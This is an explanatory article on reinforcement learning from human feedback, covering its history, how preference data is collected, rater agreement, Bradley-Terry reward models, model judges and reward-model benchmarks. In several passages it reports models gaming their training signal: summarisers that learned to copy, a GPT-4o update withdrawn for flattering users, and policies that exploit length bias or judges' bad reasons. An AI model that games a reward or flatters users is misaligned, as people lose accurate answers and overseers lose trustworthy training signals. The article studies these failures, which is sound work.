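# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it trains language models, how it fails, and how security tools use it

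## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why was it invented?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two or more of the system's outputs and pick the best. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and can then score new outputs. Further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

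### What a language model does before anyone gives it feedback

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers give it this ability through pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

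Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from helping the person who typed a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difference with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and then stopped, so only its output reads as an answer.

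The obvious fix is to show the model what answers look like. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. This helps a lot, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with imitation. The training doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to copy the bad examples in the data along with the good ones. It also requires someone who can write the right answer.

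Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. A system tries things, a number (the reward) comes back, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely next time. The rule by which the system picks its actions is its policy. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

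π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities to increase the average reward.

### The missing formula

Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward, such as the score in an Atari game, but most tasks people want a machine to do don't come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the idea will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted.

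Writing is no easier to score, because nobody has a formula for a good summary, let alone for a good answer to an arbitrary question. ROUGE, a common automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues cite several earlier papers that criticised it for correlating poorly with human opinion.

People who cannot write the formula can still tell a better attempt from a worse one, even for things they could never demonstrate themselves, such as how a robot with an inhuman body should move. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores.

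Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. RLHF instead collects a modest number of human comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and uses the reward model to score the system's behaviour. Most of RLHF's problems begin because the system trains against a model of people's judgement rather than the judgement itself.

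### Four papers, 2017 to 2022

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the system. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed. After 5,500 comparisons, the system had learned something on most of the games. On Enduro, a driving game, it did better than the same kind of system with access to the score, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

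They then turned to behaviours for which no score existed, the best known of which is a backflip. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers judged these clips themselves, so the backflip is more a demonstration than a test. It is still a good demonstration, because the reward for a backflip seems very hard to write by hand.

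Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It worked quickly when the goal was stylistic. They used 5,000 comparisons to train the model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. On both tasks, labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time.

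For summaries, by contrast, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers" after 60,000 comparisons. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. They liked a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers could work quickly by checking for it. Their instructions had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. The researchers wanted good summaries but openly acknowledged that they had trained the models to produce whatever labellers rewarded.

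In 2020, an overlapping team worked on summarisation, partly to fix problems in the earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback on their performance, and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those by the posts' own writers 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Some of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training for their 6.7-billion-parameter models. After they controlled for length, the feedback-trained model of that size still beat the human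 summaries about 65% of the time.

By 2022 the task had widened from summaries to anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues, again at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. Their procedure had three stages, and it is still the standard picture of RLHF:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.
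2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where stage 1 had left it.

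Ouyang and colleagues named the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a passage, they found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

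The comparison measured which answers people preferred on the sort of requests OpenAI's customers sent, so the small model's win does not show that it knew more. GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions, and it lost partly because it needed more help from the prompt. When the researchers added a few worked examples to each of GPT-3's prompts, people preferred the large InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time, down from 85%, though the small InstructGPT still beat GPT-3. Lambert similarly says that training on preferences mostly changes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

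Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values at large. A second set of labellers, whose judgements had played no part in the training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language benchmarks until the researchers mixed some pretraining back in. It also showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, and it could still miss a false premise or give a long, hedging answer to a simple question.

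Other researchers have since changed who or what judges the responses and how those judgements are used to train the model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's judgements under written principles. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used the result of the check as the reward, a method it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

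These additions have broadened what people mean by "RLHF". Strictly, the term means collecting comparisons from people, fitting a reward model to them, and applying reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses roughly this definition and treats AI feedback as a distinct technique. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise defines verifiable rewards by contrast with models of human preference. Used loosely, "RLHF" can refer to nearly any training after pretraining, and sometimes to any product that asks users for thumbs-up ratings.

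### How human feedback gets into security tools

Security teams also make judgements that are hard to express as a formula. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its monitoring software raises an alert when something looks suspicious, such as one account logging in from two continents within an hour. Someone then does alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how urgent it is and what to do next. If the account's owner was only using a company connection that routes through another country, the alert is a false positive, meaning there was no attack. An experienced analyst may see this at a glance but struggle to write down a rule for it.

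Two public catalogues also come up often. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in particular software. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of weakness behind such flaws. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where a program lets a visitor's text run as part of a database command.

Human feedback can reach a security tool by three routes. The first is through the general-purpose model the tool is built on, which may already have gone through RLHF at the laboratory that made it. The tool then inherits the preferences of labellers who judged stories, summaries and brainstorming lists, as well as the laboratory's decisions about refusing dangerous requests. Those decisions affect how the tool responds when an analyst asks how an exploit works, whether or not anyone considered analysts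 when making them.

A developer can also tune a model on security dialogue. The developer collects several answers to the same question, such as one about malware or a firewall rule, has a judge mark the best one, and trains the model on the result. This is the closest to InstructGPT's method, though the judge may be another model instead of a person, and the developer may train without a reward model.

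The last route is through the SOC itself. Each time an analyst closes an alert as a false positive or passes it to a senior colleague, the tool can record the decision, and its maker can use the record to change how the tool handles later alerts. This is human feedback in the ordinary sense, and it is attractive because analysts already produce it as part of their jobs. But a verdict on an alert is not a comparison between two responses, and it becomes RLHF only if someone uses it to train a reward model and then trains a policy against that model. Fitting a classifier to old verdicts is supervised learning, and pasting them into a model's prompt doesn't train the model.

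## How are human judgements collected, and what do they measure?

Preference data, the record of people's comparisons, comes mostly from paid contractors, so the data depends on who the contractors are, what the researchers told them to look for and how much they could check. The InstructGPT team at OpenAI and Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic both described this work in detail in 2022. The Anthropic team collected about 160,000 comparisons to train a chat assistant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

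### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write the first batch of prompts because people using the original GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and stripped personal details from the training set. About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and about 15% were questions. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose what to ask for in open-ended conversations with the model.

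The model then generates responses for people to judge. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at once, which is efficient because ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two responses at each turn of a conversation and continued from the one they picked. Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, so Anthropic kept improving those responses. It used an early reward model to select some of them from a larger batch, usually of 16, and in the last phase it gave the crowdworkers newly trained models roughly every week.

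The instructions can change the result as much as the choice of rater. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The researchers also told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges on simple questions.

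Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two model responses. This gave a thorough picture of how the model could misbehave, but the researchers concluded that it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour and advised others to have people pick the better response.

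OpenAI screened its contractors by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were best, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. It also graded the answers they wrote to delicate prompts. Anthropic looked at its most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote well and held interesting conversations, guessing that they would also be good judges. It also tried having workers review each other's choices, but those who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement would have penalised them.

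Finally, the rater records a judgement. InstructGPT's labellers gave each response a score from 1 to 7, flagged problems such as made-up facts, and then ranked the whole set. The reward model learned only from the rankings, excluding ties. Anthropic's crowdworkers marked how strongly they preferred one response over another, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

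People's comparisons are more consistent than their scores partly because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater used the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. A harsh rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner, and the study's raters agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

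A comparison between two answers always favours one, even if both are wrong. Cheng argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that a rater has to combine accuracy, tone, length, safety and much else into a single choice, and that nobody can tell from the record which of them decided it.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer in a chat product is a far cheaper way to collect judgements than paying contractors. The users who click them wrote the questions and know what they wanted, while contractors have to guess. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, judged strangers' prompts without seeing the context they came from.

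But a click comes with no second answer for comparison. A thumbs-down might mean the answer was wrong, too long, or not what the user wanted to hear. Users also choose when to click, so delighted or annoyed people are probably over-represented. Some training methods can still use single good-or-bad labels, including Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Cheng discusses. The harder problem is that a click measures how an answer felt at the time. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users after training that drew partly on such clicks. Contractors' comparisons share some of this weakness, because they don't show whether the advice worked either.

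### How often raters agree

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. InstructGPT's labellers chose between pairs, where guessing would have given about 50%, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group of labellers, who had no part in training the model and had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, which suggests that the test did little to improve agreement.

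Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 examples, not agreement between one crowdworker and another.

More qualified raters don't seem to agree much more often. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, hired 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The pairs were hard to judge because the researchers had already thrown out the weaker reports. The experts agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

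These figures limit how accurate a reward model can look. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time, and each independently matches a common majority view with probability p. They agree when both match that view or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.27 = 0, which gives p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. A reward model that had learned the majority view perfectly would therefore match one rater's choice only about 84% of the time. The other 16% of the labels are individual departures from the majority, which the model cannot predict. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% accuracy for reward models on the labellers they had learned from, which looks much better against a maximum of about 84% than against 100%.

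The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. At the opposite extreme, raters might all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. That also produces 73% agreement (0.46 + 0.54/2), but even a perfect model could then match a rater's choices at most 73% of the time. The real ceiling should be between 73% and 84%, but we can't determine it more precisely from the agreement rate alone.

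Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate between their experts as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels, and they attribute most of the remaining error of their best model, which scores 65.68%, to ambiguous pairs. The bound holds only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts choose at random. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority vote of three experts, which the researchers scored against, about 92% of the time. Their model may have much more room to improve than they suggest.

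People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent on choices they had first marked as "much better" (73.9%) than on those marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The sample is tiny, but if the result holds up, a good part of the disagreement between raters doesn't come from differences in their values.

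In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some recorded judgements aren't preferences at all. One rater in a public dataset scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three separate occasions. Another scored a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, and a rewording of the same request 0.

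These are extreme cases, and they come from scores, which are noisier than comparisons. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. More worryingly, they found that the errors tend in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that dropping them produces a better reward model.

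Some disagreement between annotators comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

### Whose preferences, and what averaging does to them

Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers also shaped the data by writing the labellers' instructions and settling edge cases, as did the customers who supplied the prompts. OpenAI had admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

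Ouyang and colleagues tested how well these preferences carry over from one group of labellers to another. They trained reward models on the judgements of four fifths of their labellers and measured how accurately the models predicted those of the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests that the preferences do carry over, but the same company had recruited all the labellers and given them the same instructions, so the result may not hold for other people.

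When raters disagree, the usual procedure pools their choices. If 60 out of 100 raters want a blunt answer to a question about a medical prognosis and 40 want a gentle one, the pooled data favours bluntness. Training for the highest score then pushes the model towards being blunt with everyone, so it may hardly ever give the gentle answer that 40% of raters preferred. The InstructGPT researchers could not see such splits in most of their comparisons because, to save money, they had paid only one labeller for each.

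When raters disagree, one approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is from items that several people have labelled, and use those scores in training, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues against treating disagreement as mere error, because several answers can be acceptable and a single target answer hides the others. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context.

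The two approaches treat a rater who often dissents in opposite ways, and which one is right depends on why the rater dissents. Repeating some questions helps identify careless raters, because they are unlikely to give the same minority answer each time. But consistent raters may still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". The remedy in that case is clearer instructions.

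### Raters can only judge what they can check

In its longer instructions, Anthropic warned crowdworkers that the model had no internet access, often invented websites, and should not be rewarded for falsehoods. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking, but a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch. Crowdworkers must miss subtler mistakes more often, and each one they miss trains the reward model to score confident falsehoods highly.

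OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. This keeps some bad labels out of the data, but it leaves the hardest questions with few labels or none. A contractor who compares two explanations of the Log4j flaw without knowing Java is mostly judging how well they are written. Public preference data from security specialists is scarce.

### Letting a model do the judging

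In AI feedback, a language model takes the human rater's place. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, the best-known version, works like this:

1. The researchers start with a model that they have already trained to be helpful, and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.
2. They show the model its own answer along with a principle from a written list, the constitution. The model criticises the answer and rewrites it, and the process repeats with other principles.
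3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model reads both answers and one of the principles, and the probability it gives to each option becomes the label.
5. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

People still judge helpfulness in this scheme, but for harmlessness they contribute a short document of principles instead of tens of thousands of choices. This is cheaper, and it makes the standard public, since anyone can read a principle and object to it. But the model's behaviour then depends on how good the principles are, as Guruprakash and Krithika note in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

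Cheng argues that written prohibitions also make a better training signal than preferences, because "what is wrong with this answer?" has definite, checkable answers, unlike "which is better?". This argument is persuasive for false statements and broken formats, but much less so for harm. Cheng gives generating malware as an example of a clear violation, but a defender may need a working sample to test a detection tool.

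The evidence on how well models can replace human judges is mixed. *TaP* (2025) compared judges on 300 pairs of answers. Human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, a person and a model agreed up to 90.33% of the time, and models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Agreement between models shows that they are consistent, but not that they are right, since models that make the same mistake also agree.

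Automatic judges do worse on harder pairs. GPT-5 matched the majority verdict of Lv and colleagues' experts only 59.93% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where users compared answers to their own questions, a model judge predicted their choices with 59.6% accuracy. The automatic judges in that study also favoured answers that drew on the user's stored personal details much more often than the users did. Collecting more labels from such judges would only reinforce this systematic bias.

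### Grading with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, much like a marking scheme for an exam. By 2026 rubrics had become a common way to grade long answers that no program can check. Suppose a model has written a report on a data-protection law, and the rubric has three criteria: accurate citation of the statute (weight 5), coverage of the penalties (weight 3) and readability (weight 2). In the method that Lv and colleagues use, a judge model marks the report from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the researchers rescale each mark to run from 0 to 1. Marks of 7, 10 and 4 become 2/3, 1 and 1/3. The reward is the weighted average:

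(5 × 2/3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.70

With a rubric, a low score can be traced to a particular criterion, which isn't possible with a bare comparison, but someone has to write the rubric. Scores from general-purpose rubrics written by people matched the experts' preferences between reports 48.78% of the time, no better than chance. Scores from rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question matched them 60.80% of the time.

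The researchers then trained a smaller model, the one that reached 65.68%, to write rubrics. It received a reward of +1 when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher and −1 otherwise, plus a reward for rubrics that another model rated as well made. They used its rubrics to train a research agent, whose score on a public benchmark of research reports rose from 41.8 to 49.3. Training with GPT-5's rubrics gave a score of 43.4. Model judges also grade that benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning what model judges score highly.

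These rubrics save experts from grading every new report, but they still depend on the experts' original comparisons. The rubric writer reached 64.81% when trained only on those comparisons, within a percentage point of the full method, and 61.50% when trained only on the other model's evaluation of its rubrics.

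## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

A comparison records which of two responses won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. Most reward models get that number using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives every response a hidden score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one response beats the other.

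### The Bradley–Terry model

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers look for the ones that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss. Each comparison contributes

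loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater prefers A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater prefers B. Training then raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 0.69 if the rater preferred B, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

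Disagreement between raters also limits how low the loss can go. If 69 out of 100 raters chose A, a score gap of 0.8 would match that split, but the average loss would still be 0.62. A model that gave every pair equal odds would have a loss of 0.69.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to both, to get 101.2 and 100.4, changes neither the probability nor the loss. This is true even if the added constant is different for every prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good, and the comparisons don't show that a 1.2 on a cooking question is better than a 0.4 on a legal one. OpenAI's InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the responses its contractors had written averaged zero.

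Bradley–Terry also assumes that all responses to a prompt fit on a single scale. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A has to beat C 83% of the time. In a real group, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

### From language model to reward model

Developers build a reward model from a language model, usually one that has already had some fine-tuning, because scoring a response requires understanding it. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and its final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which turns the list at the end of the response into a single score. They then train on the comparisons, usually adjusting the whole model.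 *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) includes among its baselines a variant that takes less compute because it trains only the reward head.

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it is built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is good at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times larger built on Llama.

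Developers usually train the reward model on each comparison only once (one "epoch"). When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores widens, so a model that has memorised the pair can keep reducing its loss without learning anything useful. The InstructGPT team found that their reward model overfit even in a single pass when they shuffled the comparisons into the dataset, because each response appeared in several of them. For example, if contractors rank nine responses, each appears in eight comparisons. The team instead processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

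One epoch is a sensible default, but some good reward models are trained for longer. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues list from their own training runs were trained for two epochs, and several models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in reinforcement learning.

### Reward models that write before they judge

A single number doesn't show why a response scored well. A generative reward model, which can still produce text, reads the prompt and both responses and writes an assessment ending in a verdict that a program extracts. An ordinary chat model can do this with suitable instructions. Developers can also train a specialised judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the recorded preference.

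That reward ignores the judge's reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its bullet points still gets the full reward, and a policy trained against that judge may learn to write bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

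The researchers compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which picked the right response in 88.5% and 87.9% of pairs from one benchmark. A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the reasons they gave and rejected those behind 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers trained the same policy with each reward model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

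Further training on verdicts alone raised the Qwen3-14B judge's accuracy on a set of human preferences from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then rewarded the judge only when its reasons also matched a reference explanation. Accuracy rose to 76.3%, and the share with bad reasons fell to 29.2%. A policy trained against this judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for one trained against the verdict-only judge and 53.9 before training.

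Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the answers against them, so "bad reasons" partly means "reasons unlike Gemini's". A model's written reasons may also differ from the process that produced its verdict. But the two judges with nearly equal accuracy produced very different policies, regardless of Gemini's assessment of their reasoning.

### Testing reward models

The usual test is to give a reward model several responses, one of which is known to be best, and count how often it scores that one highest. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), contained pairs of responses covering chat, reasoning and safety. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

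RewardBench 2 is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. They test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The remaining prompts have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

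In June 2025, the best model that Malik and colleagues tested was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, which scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5%. In February 2026, Lai and colleagues reported 93.4% for a version of GPT-5, but they had split each set of four responses into three pairs, where guessing scores 50%, and dropped the questions with several right answers. A judge that is right on 93.4% of the pairs would get all three right for about 81% of prompts if its mistakes were independent (0.934³), and for more if they clustered on the same prompts. We therefore can't use the two results to measure how much the best judges have improved.

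Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on it. Newer benchmarks cover narrower questions. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models handle individual preferences, and reports that its scores track the quality of the resulting policies much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how people use the model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

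Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some higher-scoring ones barely helped, because they were built from a different model than the policy. The researchers advise using a top-scoring reward model's recipe on one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

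*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relationship. Across 13 reward models used to train four small language models, the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement, but a GPT judge gave similar trends.

One explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. Some mistakes even help training. In a toy example, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a true reward of 1, a decent response 0.8 and all the others −1, and started with a policy much more likely to write the decent response than the best one. When trained on the true rewards, the policy settled on the decent response and stayed there for a long time.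 When the researchers wrongly scored the decent response −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores. A reward model could rank every response correctly but score them so similarly that the scores give the policy little signal to learn from, a problem that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses.

### Why a low error is not enough

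In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly led to worse responses in PPO training. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes what the language model writes, while best-of-N sampling only picks among responses the model already writes.

A reward model typically learns from responses written by the SFT model. Suppose those responses are between 50 and 150 words long, and raters tend to prefer the longer ones. A reward model that adds 0.01 to the score for every word might fit the comparisons well. The policy then learns to write more, and eventually produces 600 words when 150 would be enough. The reward model scores the 600-word response 4.5 points higher than the 150-word one, which implies a 99% chance that people prefer it. The training data has no comparisons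 of responses that long, so it contains no evidence against this prediction.

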